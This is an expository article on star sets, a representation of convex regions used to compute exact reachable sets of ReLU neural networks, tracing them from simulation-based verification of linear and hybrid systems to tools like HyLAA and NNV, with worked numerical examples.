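# Star sets for computing the exact reachable sets of neural networks

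## ReLU networks, reachable sets and the convex sets that describe them

A star set is a way of storing a convex region of a many-dimensional space. (A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) Researchers use star sets mostly in neural network verification, which aims to prove that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. Running the network on sample inputs cannot prove this, because a set such as "all images close to this one" is infinite and the samples always leave some out. Verification instead does one calculation on the whole set.

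Computer scientists applied this idea to ordinary software before they applied it to neural networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes formal verification as proving that an existing program satisfies a precise specification, and reachability analysis as the part that determines whether a system can ever get into an undesirable state. It distinguishes both from falsification, the search for a single input that violates the specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program satisfies its specification.

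### Networks and their reachable sets

A feedforward neural network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, which means that it multiplies the vector by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. It then applies an activation function to each entry separately. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Layer k therefore computes

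xₖ = ReLU(Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

and the last layer often leaves out the ReLU. Each entry of a layer's vector belongs to one neuron. A neuron is on if its value before the ReLU is at least 0 and off if that value is negative.

The reachable set of a network for a set X of inputs is the set of all outputs that the network produces from X. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define it one layer at a time in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*: R₁ contains ReLU(W₁x + b₁) for every x in X, R₂ contains ReLU(W₂r + b₂) for every r in R₁, and so on to the last layer. A program thus needs only two operations, computing the image of a set under an affine map and computing the image of a set under a layer of ReLUs.

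The rule to verify is a safe region S in the space of outputs, usually defined by a list of linear inequalities Cy ≤ d. Everything outside S is the unsafe region. The network is safe on X exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe region do not overlap. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of image classification, where X contains every image within a distance ε of a chosen one, and S contains the outputs in which the correct label scores higher than every other label. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) defines the task in nearly the same words for networks that take graphs as input, and still builds on star sets.

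Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [-1, 1]. The first layer computes

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2,

and then r1 = max(0, z1) and r2 = max(0, z2). The output is y = r1 + r2. The question is whether y is always at most 2.5, so the unsafe region is everything above 2.5.

### Polytopes, linear programs and zonotopes

The input set in this example is a square, which is a polytope, meaning a bounded set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. The list of inequalities is called the polytope's halfspace form, because the points that satisfy any one of them make up half of the space. The square's halfspace form is x1 ≤ 1, −x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, −x2 ≤ 1. Its corners also describe it, since the square is the smallest convex set that contains (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Either description determines the other, but converting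 between them can take a lot of computation.

The affine map of the first layer has the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and adds nothing. It turns the square by 45 degrees, reflects it and stretches it, so that the pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). In halfspace form the diamond is

z1 + z2 ≤ 2, z1 − z2 ≤ 2, −z1 + z2 ≤ 2, −z1 − z2 ≤ 2.

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. For example, maximising x1 + x2 over the input square gives 2, at the corner (1, 1), so 2 is the largest value that z1 can take. More generally, Liu and colleagues bound a neuron's value over a polytope with two LPs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. An LP solver can also detect that no point meets all the constraints, so programs can use it to test whether a polytope is empty.

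A zonotope is a special kind of polytope. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines it by a center c and a matrix G whose columns are the generators: the zonotope consists of all points c + Gβ in which every coefficient in β ranges freely over [−1, 1]. The diamond is a zonotope with center (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the coefficients are simply x1 and x2. With a third generator, say (1, 0), the diamond would become a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its center, since flipping the sign of β gives the opposite point. A triangle therefore cannot be a zonotope, which matters as soon as a ReLU cuts the diamond. (Star sets keep the center and the vectors but allow other linear constraints on the coefficients, and so can describe the triangle too.)

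### Why the reachable set is a union of polytopes

An affine map sends a polytope to a polytope. The ReLU is piecewise linear, and it switches from one linear piece to another only where some neuron's input changes sign. An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on and which are off, and a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns. For a fixed pattern, the ReLU is multiplication by a diagonal matrix P with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

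Liu and colleagues write this as a formula. If Z is the polytope of inputs to the ReLUs, the points of Z with the pattern P are those with (I − 2P)z ≤ 0, where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entry of I − 2P is −1 for a neuron that is on, which gives −z ≤ 0, and +1 for a neuron that is off, which gives z ≤ 0. This adds n linear inequalities, so the piece is also a polytope (perhaps an empty one), and so is its image under P. The output of the layer is the union of these images over all patterns. A point where a neuron equals exactly 0 belongs to more than one piece, but its image is the same in each because the neuron outputs 0 either way. The next layer does the same to each polytope in the union, so after any finite number of layers the reachable set is still a finite union of polytopes.

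The small network has four patterns. The pair (r1, r2) and the output come out as follows.

| Neurons that are on | Inputs | Set of (r1, r2) | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2·x1 | [0, 2] |
| z1 only | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
| z2 only | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | x1 − x2 | [0, 2] |
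| neither | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | the point (0, 0) | 0 | {0} |

So y ranges over exactly [0, 2], and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds by a margin of 0.5. We can also check this without the table. Since max(0, a) + max(0, b) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, y is the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, none of which exceeds 2 on the square. If the limit had been 1.5, the same calculation would have found a counterexample, the input (1, 0), which gives y = 2.

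The second column of the table splits the input square into four triangles, and the network is a single affine function on each. ReLU networks of any depth are piecewise affine in the same way. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses this property to explain a network's decisions, since each activation pattern corresponds to a polytope of inputs, in halfspace form, where every output is a single linear expression.

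In this example the two segments lie along the edges of the triangle, so the union is convex, but it usually is not. If the set before the ReLUs is the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), the ReLUs map its left half to the vertical segment from (0, 1) to the origin and its right half to the horizontal segment from the origin to (1, 0). The resulting L-shape does not contain the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) of its two ends, so it is not convex and no single polytope equals it.

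Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved the union result and computed such a union for a randomly generated network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven neurons and two outputs. With 49 ReLUs, the upper limit is 2⁴⁹ patterns, about 560 trillion, but the program ended with only 1,250 polytopes because most patterns do not occur for any input in the cube they used. The run took 1,238 seconds on a personal computer, or 705 seconds using four processor cores. As a check, they ran the network on 8,000 sample inputs and found every output inside the computed set, though this would not detect surplus regions. The paper's printed formula for patterns with some neurons on and some off omits the final multiplication by P, which the derivation just above it includes. On the diamond, the printed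 formula would put (1, −1) among the outputs, which is wrong because a ReLU never gives a negative number.

### Sets that are too large

Handling 1,250 polytopes is manageable, but the number can double with each neuron whose value before the ReLU can be either positive or negative over the input set. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which computes its reachable sets with star sets, describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks. The usual remedy is to compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and possibly other points.

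The crudest over-approximation for the small network comes from interval arithmetic, which tracks each neuron's smallest and largest value and ignores how the neurons depend on each other. Both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2], so r1 and r2 lie in [0, 2], and their sum lies in [0, 4]. This proves y ≤ 4, because the interval contains every real output and does not overlap the unsafe region. It does not settle whether y ≤ 2.5. The interval includes values above 2.5, but only because it allows pairs such as r1 = r2 = 2. That pair would need x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, so x1 = 2, which is outside the square. In general, an overlap with the unsafe region may come from real outputs or from points that the over-approximation added, and the over-approximation does not distinguish between them.

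Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". They call it complete if it also never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is a true violation. Exact reachability is sound and complete, while over-approximation is sound but not complete. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks that run in a feedback loop. Its test on the computed sets is sufficient for safety in general, and also necessary when those sets are exact.

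Loose bounds also cause problems inside a network. Add a neuron to the next layer of the example, z3 = 2.5 − r1 − r2. This is 2.5 − y, so its true range is [0.5, 2.5]. Its ReLU therefore changes nothing, and the exact calculation needs no new case for it. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 2.5] instead. A program that relied on that range would treat z3 as an unstable neuron, one whose value before the ReLU can be negative or positive on the given set, and would split or enlarge sets unnecessarily. Checking whether z3 can be negative is the same as checking whether y can exceed 2.5.

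### The trouble with affine maps in halfspace form

Both exact and approximate calculations apply an affine map at every layer, and some affine maps are hard to apply to a set in halfspace form. The map from the square to the diamond was easy because it has an inverse, x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/2. Substituting these into the four inequalities of the square gives the four inequalities of the diamond. A map that loses information has no inverse. Switching a neuron off loses information because multiplying by P drops a coordinate, and so does the map of any layer with fewer neurons than the one before it.

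Take the simplest case, the projection of the diamond onto the z1 axis. The answer is plainly the interval [−2, 2]. To get it from the inequalities one has to find every z1 for which some suitable z2 exists. Two of the inequalities bound z2 from above, by 2 − z1 and 2 + z1, and two bound it from below, by z1 − 2 and −2 − z1. A suitable z2 exists exactly when each lower bound is at most each upper bound, which makes four comparisons:

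- z1 − 2 ≤ 2 − z1, so z1 ≤ 2
- z1 − 2 ≤ 2 + z1, which always holds
- −2 − z1 ≤ 2 − z1, which always holds
- −2 − z1 ≤ 2 + z1, so z1 ≥ −2

Two of the four inequalities are redundant, and a program has to find and discard them. This way of eliminating variables is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. *Polytopes, polyhedra, and the Farkas lemma* (2022) gives the number of inequalities left after eliminating one variable as the number of upper bounds on it times the number of lower bounds, plus the number of inequalities in which it does not appear. If m inequalities are split evenly between upper and lower bounds, m²/4 remain. Twenty inequalities can become 100 after one elimination and, if every later step also reached the limit, 2,500 after the second and more than 1.5 million after the third. A first layer that takes a 784-pixel image to 50 neurons requires 734 eliminations.

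Tiwary (2008), in *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes*, proved that computing the halfspace form of a polytope's projection from the halfspace form of the polytope is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in general in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. This result is for arbitrary projection directions, and the same paper gives a polynomial algorithm for directions that meet a non-degeneracy condition.

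An affine map is easy to apply to a polytope whose corners are known. The diamond's corners project to 2, 0, −2 and 0, and solving an LP for each point shows whether it is redundant. The implementation by Liu and colleagues therefore converts a polytope from halfspace form to its corners, maps the corners, and converts back. But the list of corners can also become too long. The box of allowed images around a 784-pixel picture has 1,568 inequalities and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A star set avoids both problems by putting its inequalities on the coefficients, where an affine map leaves them unchanged.

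## How star sets arose from simulating linear systems

The idea of putting the inequalities on the coefficients is older than its use on networks. It comes from the study of machines whose state changes continuously, such as vehicles, helicopters and connected water tanks. Engineers store the state of such a machine as a vector x, for example a velocity and a position, and describe its motion with a differential equation, which gives the rate of change x′ in every state. In the linear case the equation is

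x′ = A(t)x + B(t),

where the matrix A(t) and the vector B(t) may change with time. The safety question resembles the one for networks: does any state in a given starting set lead to an unsafe state within a time limit?

*Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* (Duggirala and Viswanathan, 2016) compared two existing ways of checking whether a linear system can reach an unsafe state. The first tracks the corners of a polytope of starting states, because the polytope at a later time is the smallest convex set that contains the moved corners. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the amount of computation grows quickly with n. The second cuts the starting set into small pieces and simulates the system from the middle of each by solving its equation numerically. It then wraps a tube around each simulated path, wide enough to hold every path from the same piece. When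 the unsafe states lie close to the reachable ones, the tubes have to be thin, which requires more pieces. Duggirala and Viswanathan's own method needs n + 1 simulations, however many corners the starting set has and however close the unsafe states are.

### Superposition

Write ξ(x, t) for the state at time t of a system that started in state x. For a linear equation the solution has the form

ξ(x, t) = Φ(t)x + g(t).

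The matrix Φ(t) depends only on A, and is the matrix exponential e^(At) if A is constant. The vector g(t) is the accumulated effect of B up to time t. Neither depends on the starting state, so for any fixed t, the later state is an affine function of the starting state.

Now start the system from x0 and again from x0 + v. The term g(t) cancels when we subtract the two results, which leaves ξ(x0 + v, t) − ξ(x0, t) = Φ(t)v. Applying this to several vectors at once gives

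ξ(x0 + α1v1 + … + αnvn, t) = ξ(x0, t) + α1v1′ + … + αnvn′,

where vi′ = ξ(x0 + vi, t) − ξ(x0, t). This is the superposition principle. The right-hand side needs one simulation from x0 and one from each x0 + vi, which makes n + 1, and the same simulations serve for every time along their paths. The coefficients are the same on both sides. So if the starting set contains the points x0 + α1v1 + … + αnvn whose coefficients meet some condition, the set at time t contains the points built from the new center and the new vectors whose coefficients meet that same condition.

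Duggirala and Viswanathan named this representation a generalized star set. It consists of a center x0, a list V of at most n basis vectors, and a predicate P, which is true or false for each vector α of coefficients. The set contains every point x0 + α1v1 + α2v2 + … for which P(α) is true. Their definition allows any predicate, so the set may be non-convex or unbounded. Linear inequalities give a polytope, and a suitable quadratic inequality gives an ellipsoid.

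### A car with two kinds of starting set

Their example is a car that moves along a line with constant acceleration 2. Its state is the pair (velocity, position). The center is (3, 3), the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicate is −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1, so the car's initial velocity and position are each between 2 and 4.

After time t the velocity has grown by 2t and the position by t times the starting velocity plus t². Three simulations up to time 2 therefore give:

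| Start | State at time 2 | Difference from the center's path |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the center | (7, 13) | |
| (4, 3) | (8, 15) | (1, 2) |
| (3, 4) | (7, 14) | (0, 1) |

The reachable set at time 2 is a star set with center (7, 13), basis vectors (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the same predicate as before. Its points are (7 + α1, 13 + 2α1 + α2), which fill a parallelogram with corners (8, 16), (8, 14), (6, 12) and (6, 10).

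Suppose the car starts in a disc of radius 1 around (3, 3). The predicate becomes α1² + α2² ≤ 1, and the three simulations can be reused because they don't depend on the predicate. The reachable set is now an ellipse around (7, 13). Its largest position is 13 + √5, about 15.2, compared with 16 for the box, so the car could reach a wall at position 15.5 from the box but not from the disc. (The paper prints the disc's predicate as (α1 − 3)² + (α2 − 3)² ≤ 1, which counts the center twice and would describe a disc around (6, 6).) The same simulations would also give the reachable set for a ring such as 0.25 ≤ α1² + α2² ≤ 1, which is not convex.

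Moving a general star set is easy, but checking whether it contains unsafe states may be hard. If the predicates are linear, the check can be done by solving a linear program. For non-convex and unbounded starting sets, Duggirala and Viswanathan used Z3, a solver for logical formulas, which took between 1.0 and 2.7 seconds on systems with three or five variables. The later tools all restrict the predicate to linear constraints.

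### Errors and first results

Duggirala and Viswanathan accounted for numerical error in the simulations. They assumed a solver that returns, for each short time interval, a region of diameter at most ε that is guaranteed to contain the true path. They built a star set from the middles of these regions and enlarged it by 3ε in every direction. The enlargement covers an error of at most ε in the center, plus the error in the n basis vectors. Each vector can be off by at most 2ε, and if the vectors are chosen so that no coefficient exceeds 1/n, their combined error is also at most 2ε. Because each region covers a whole time interval, the enlarged set also contains the states between time steps.

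On a helicopter model with 28 variables, the method took 29 simulations, although a box in 28 dimensions has about 268 million corners. It finished in 4.8 seconds, while SpaceEx, an established verification tool, took about two minutes. Duggirala and Viswanathan claim their method is at least ten times as fast as SpaceEx, but their timings show this only for the helicopter, an insulin model and a platoon of vehicles, where SpaceEx ran out of time. On the three water-tank models, the method is about five times as fast.

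### Mode switches add constraints

A linear hybrid system has several modes, each with its own linear differential equation. For example, a machine may change modes when its controller starts to brake. A mode's invariant is the condition that must hold for the system to stay in it, and a guard is the condition under which the system may switch to another mode. In *Rigorous Simulation-Based Analysis of Linear Hybrid Systems*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) extended star sets to linear hybrid systems whose invariants and guards are lists of linear inequalities.

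A list of linear inequalities on x has the form Gx ≤ h. Every point of a star set is x = c + Vα, so the condition becomes GVα ≤ h − Gc, a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients α. A program can intersect the star set with the region Gx ≤ h by adding these inequalities to the predicate, without changing the center or the basis vectors.

At time 1 the car's star set has center (5, 7) and basis vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1), so its position is 7 + α1 + α2. Suppose the car can switch to a braking mode once its position is at least 8. The braking mode then starts from the same center and vectors with one more constraint, α1 + α2 ≥ 1, which shrinks the box of coefficients to a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Applying this triangle to the original center and vectors gives the triangle of starting states with corners (4, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 4), which contains exactly the starts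 from which the car can brake at time 1. Since switches and invariants only add constraints, any α that satisfies a late predicate also satisfies all the earlier ones, and it identifies a complete path from the starting set. In *Extracting Counterexamples Induced by Safety Violation in Linear Hybrid Systems*, Goyal and Duggirala use this property to find, for instance, the path that stays unsafe for the longest time, by requiring one α to satisfy the unsafe condition at several consecutive steps.

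Enforcing an invariant by cutting each star set separately isn't enough, because states that left the permitted region might seem to come back. Bak and Duggirala therefore carry every constraint forward to all later steps. *HyLAA*, their paper on the tool of that name (Hybrid Linear Automata Analyzer), gives an example in which the states circle the origin and the invariant requires y ≤ 5.1. Most paths rise above 5.1 and later come down again, and these must be removed permanently. One of SpaceEx's algorithms postponed this pruning and produced a set that was much too large. Carrying the constraints forward left the final star set with 79 constraints, and dropping the redundant ones reduced this to 25.

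Guards cause worse growth because they multiply the number of star sets. If a guard is open at ten successive time steps, ten star sets enter the next mode, and three such switches produce a thousand. HyLAA merges these sets into one larger star set. If the merged set reaches another guard but HyLAA finds no real path that reaches it, HyLAA splits the set again.

### What simulation-equivalent reachability leaves out

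HyLAA computes the simulation-equivalent reachable set, Bak and Duggirala's term for the set of all states that a simulation with a fixed time step h can visit from the starting set. If the tool reports that a system is unsafe, it also produces a path to an unsafe state. The linear program that finds the overlap with the unsafe states returns a vector α, and multiplying it by the basis vectors at each earlier step gives the whole trajectory.

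This set leaves out the states between the steps, which the 2016 method had included. *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) shows the consequence in a model of a building, where one variable enters the unsafe range around time 0.07 and leaves it before 0.1. HyLAA reported the model safe with a step of 0.1 and found the violation with a step of 0.01. SpaceEx and similar tools do account for the time between steps. Bak and Duggirala mention that, for systems whose equation doesn't change with time, the problem can be fixed by bounding all the states of the first step with some other method and using that larger set as the starting set.

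HyLAA also treats its simulations and its floating-point arithmetic as exact. As a check, Bak and Duggirala simulated each unsafe path again at higher accuracy and found that it ended very close to the predicted state. This supports the "unsafe" answers, but the same check can't be done for "safe" answers because they come with no path to simulate.

### Inputs and ten thousand dimensions

Real systems also respond to wind, noise or a driver's commands. Bak and Duggirala, in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, let an input u take any value in a polytope and change at every step. From one step to the next the state then follows

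xᵢ₊₁ = e^(Ah)xᵢ + Muᵢ,

where the fixed matrix M describes how an input held for one step moves the state. The inputs at each step are new free choices, so each step adds new basis vectors, with coefficients of their own and constraints on them. (Adding two sets point by point like this is called a Minkowski sum.) For this reason Bak and Duggirala dropped the limit of n basis vectors from the definition.

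With 3 inputs and 271 state variables, a star set has about 8,500 coefficients after 2,742 steps. Solving a linear program of that size at every step would be slow, so HyLAA uses two shortcuts to avoid most of the work. First, the largest value of a linear function over a sum of sets is the sum of its largest values over each set, so HyLAA keeps a running total of these values and solves the full program only if the total reaches the unsafe limit. Second, consecutive linear programs differ very little, because each part's predicate stays the same and its vectors change only slightly, so the solver can start each one from the previous solution.

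Bak and Duggirala tested HyLAA on nine benchmark models that Tran, Nguyen and Johnson had proposed in 2016. One, with 271 variables, models part of the International Space Station, and HyLAA found a violation of its original safety limit at time 13.71. The benchmark's designers had set the limits from simulations with constant inputs, and HyLAA also found no violation when the inputs were constant. S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for violations by running many simulations, made 2,000 runs in 4.5 hours and found no violation.

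The largest model, MNA5, has 10,914 variables. HyLAA took 6 hours and 23 minutes to prove that it stays within its original limits, using a time step of 0.005. SpaceEx finished only the models with 9 and 49 variables. The comparison somewhat favors HyLAA, because SpaceEx had the harder task of covering the time between steps. Bak and Duggirala also note that SpaceEx would probably have run faster with settings chosen by its developers.

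HyLAA spends most of its time computing the basis vectors. MNA5 with constant inputs has 10,923 variables, because each input counts as an extra variable, so the basis matrix at each step has about 119 million entries and takes up about 950 megabytes. *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions* compares two ways to compute this matrix. One simulates every basis vector, and the other computes e^(Ah) once and multiplies by it at each step.

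| Time step | Number of steps | Simulation | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 41 minutes | 14 hours |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 3 hours 51 minutes | over 5 days (estimate) |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 24 hours | over 53 days (estimate) |

Simulation is faster here because A contains mostly zeros and e^(Ah) does not. On the space station model, matrix multiplication was faster. At a step of 0.1, it took 2.9 seconds, while simulation took more than 7 minutes.

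### From time steps to layers

Star sets stayed in use for differential equations, and *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* (2023) defines its reachable sets with them. *Simulation-Based Reachability Analysis for High-Index Large Linear Differential Algebraic Equations* (2018) simplified the representation to a basis matrix V and linear constraints Cα ≤ d, replacing the center with a first column of V whose coefficient is fixed at 1.

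Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied star sets to ReLU networks in 2019. A time step multiplies the state by e^(Ah) and adds a vector. An affine layer likewise multiplies its input by W and adds b, so superposition holds for the layer too. In the small network of the previous section, the input square is a star set with center (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients between −1 and 1. Applying the first affine layer to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are the center and basis vectors of the diamond, which has the same predicate as the square.

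The matrix e^(Ah) always has an inverse, whereas W may not be square, but the superposition argument never uses an inverse. The ReLU has no counterpart in a single linear equation. It resembles a mode switch, because the sign of a neuron's value determines which affine map applies, and that sign condition becomes one more linear constraint on α. A network also has no states between its layers, so the gap that let HyLAA miss the building's violation does not arise.

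## The star set with linear constraints and the operations it makes cheap

When the predicate is a list of linear inequalities, a star set is the set of points

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

For a set in n dimensions with m basis vectors and p inequalities, c has n entries, V is n × m, C is p × m, and d has p entries, so a program stores (n + p)(m + 1) numbers. Tran and colleagues use this definition for ReLU networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) keeps it for the latest version of NNV, the verification tool that grew out of that work, and lets c and the basis vectors also be images, videos or the features of a graph.

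The diamond of the running example takes 18 numbers:

- the center c = (0, 0)
- the matrix V with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1)
- the predicate, which is still the input square's box: α1 ≤ 1, −α1 ≤ 1, α2 ≤ 1, −α2 ≤ 1

JuliaReach's *Star*, a documentation page for a software library that computes with sets, describes a star set as the image of its predicate under the affine map that multiplies by V and adds c. The inequalities define a polytope in the m-dimensional space of coefficients, and the affine map takes it to the n-dimensional space of neuron values. Other researchers arrived at the same object under other names. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) lists *linear star set*, *constrained zonotope*, *affine form* and *symbolic orthogonal projection*, and uses *AH-polytope*, meaning the affine image of a halfspace polytope.

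### Maps, cuts and sums

Every polytope is a star set, and writing it as one takes no arithmetic. The polytope {x : Ax ≤ b} is the star set with c = 0, V the identity matrix, C = A and d = b, because c + Vα is then α and the predicate is the original list of inequalities.

An affine map sends a star set to a star set. For a matrix W and a vector b,

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The affine map x ↦ Wx + b changes the center to Wc + b and the basis matrix to WV, and leaves the condition on α unchanged. Projecting the diamond onto the z1 axis took four comparisons by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, but with a star set it only requires keeping the first row of V. The result has center 0, basis row (1, 1) and the same box for α.

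Cutting a star set with linear inequalities Hx ≤ g adds the rows HVα ≤ g − Hc to the predicate and leaves c and V unchanged, as with the guards of a hybrid system. For example, the part of the diamond where z1 + z2 ≤ 1 is given by H = (1, 1) and g = 1. Then HV = (2, 0), so the new row is 2α1 ≤ 1. This shortens the range of α1 to −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 0.5, and the diamond becomes a rectangle with corners (1.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1.5), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The old row α1 ≤ 1 is now redundant, but it stays in the predicate until a redundancy check removes it, and that check solves a linear program for each row it tests.

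The Minkowski sum adds two sets point by point. If the second star set has center c′, basis V′ and predicate C′α′ ≤ d′, then

(c + Vα) + (c′ + V′α′) = (c + c′) + [V V′](α, α′).

The Minkowski sum of two stars adds their centers, joins their lists of basis vectors, and combines their predicates, with each predicate constraining only its own coefficients. Adding the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) to the diamond gives a star with basis vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0) and six inequalities. This star is a hexagon with corners (3, 0), (1, 2), (−1, 2), (−3, 0), (−1, −2) and (1, −2).

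The affine map with W = (1, 1) is the right way to add two neurons of the same network, because it keeps the coefficients they share. The Minkowski sum, like interval arithmetic, would ignore how the neurons depend on each other. It would give [−4, 4] for z1 + z2, which equals 2·x1 and stays within [−2, 2]. Minkowski sums are for independent quantities, such as the new input at each time step in HyLAA.

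Intersecting two star sets also takes little computation. The result keeps c + Vα and adds the other set's coefficients α′, its predicate, and the n equations c + Vα = c′ + V′α′, each written as two inequalities.

Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) point out in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* that the smallest convex set containing both star sets is also a star set. Its points are λ(c + Vα) + (1 − λ)(c′ + V′α′) with λ between 0 and 1. The products λα and (1 − λ)α′ are not linear, so we replace them with new variables β and β′. Each point is then c′ + Vβ + V′β′ + λ(c − c′), under the linear conditions Cβ ≤ λd and C′β′ ≤ (1 − λ)d′. This works if both predicates are nonempty and bounded.

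The table counts all multiplications, including those by zero. The first two operations need about as many additions as multiplications, and the others need at most a few times n additions.

| Operation | Multiplications | New coefficients | New inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map to k dimensions | kn(m + 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Cut with q inequalities | qn(m + 1) | 0 | q |
| Minkowski sum | 0 | m′ | p′ |
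| Intersection of two star sets | 0 | m′ | p′ + 2n |
| Smallest convex set containing two star sets | 0 | m′ + 1 | p′ + 2 |

In a network that takes a 784-pixel image as input and has 50 neurons in each of its first two layers, the first map needs no multiplications if the input set starts with c = 0 and the identity for V, because WV is then W. The second needs 50 × 50 × 785, or about two million, multiplications, which run in a fraction of a second. Cuts need even less computation when H picks out a single neuron, as it does for a ReLU, because HV is then a row of V or its negative.

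The last three operations make the star set's representation larger, and repeated Minkowski sums can make it very large, but the predicate matrix of such a sum is mostly zeros. Adding up 100 star sets with two coefficients and four inequalities each gives a predicate matrix with 400 rows and 200 columns, and at most 800 of its 80,000 entries are nonzero. Bak and Duggirala observe that each of their time steps adds a constant number of nonzero entries, so the growth affects a solver that stores only those entries less than one might expect.

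### Questions that need a linear program

None of these operations checks whether the star set is empty. It is empty exactly when no α satisfies Cα ≤ d, regardless of c and V, and a linear program with m variables and p constraints can decide this. In general, checking emptiness is as hard as deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, because any such system Cα ≤ d is the predicate of some star set.

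The range of a coordinate also needs linear programs. Coordinate i of a point is cᵢ + Vᵢα, where Vᵢ is row i of V, so its smallest and largest values are

cᵢ + min Vᵢα and cᵢ + max Vᵢα, subject to Cα ≤ d.

That makes two linear programs per coordinate and 2n for the whole set. Together the ranges form a box around the star set, which Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, call its bounding box. For z1 in the diamond, the two programs minimise and maximise α1 + α2 over the box and return −2 and 2. Again the reverse holds: the largest value of w·α under Cα ≤ d is the upper end of the one-dimensional star set with center 0 and basis row w, so finding ranges is as hard as linear programming itself. (If the predicate is a plain box, the answer is a sum of absolute values and needs no solver.)

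The same substitution, w·x = w·c + (w·V)α, lets us find the largest value of any linear function w·x over a star set by solving one linear program. Checking whether the star set lies inside a region in halfspace form therefore takes one linear program for each inequality.

Even checking whether a point x belongs to the set can require a linear program to find an α with Vα = x − c and Cα ≤ d. In halfspace form, one only has to plug x into the inequalities. The check is easier for the diamond because its V is invertible, so the point (1, 1) has only one possible coefficient vector, (1, 0). That vector lies in the box, so the point is in the diamond.

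### Odd cases

Despite their name, the basis vectors don't have to be linearly independent, so a point can come from more than one α. The hexagon, for example, has three basis vectors in two dimensions, and its point (1, 0) comes from both α = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and α = (0, 0, 1). The proofs above still hold because they never assume that α is unique.

Basis vectors can also become dependent when a neuron switches off. Setting z2 to 0 multiplies V by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which leaves the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both basis vectors are now (1, 0), and the diamond collapses to the segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), although the predicate is still a two-dimensional box. Keeping both vectors is simpler than replacing them with a single one whose coefficient is γ = α1 + α2, because finding the inequalities on γ means projecting the predicate, the computationally heavy step that star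 sets avoid.

To turn a neuron off, its row of V and its entry in the center must both be set to 0. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, a page of NNV's documentation, describes this step as setting the neuron's generator column to zero, but on the same page the columns of V are the basis vectors, and each neuron has a row. Zeroing the second column of the diamond's V would leave the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), which give a segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). That segment contains negative values of the neuron that is supposed to be off.

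Cutting the diamond with z1 + z2 ≤ −3 adds the row 2α1 ≤ −3, which contradicts −α1 ≤ 1, so no coefficients remain. *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* calls such a star set infeasible. The cut leaves the center and two basis vectors unchanged, and every later affine map can still be applied to them, so a program that skips the emptiness check can carry an empty set through the whole network.

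A star set's center can lie outside the set even when the set is nonempty. For example, cutting the diamond with z1 + z2 ≥ 1 leaves the center at (0, 0), which is outside the remaining strip.

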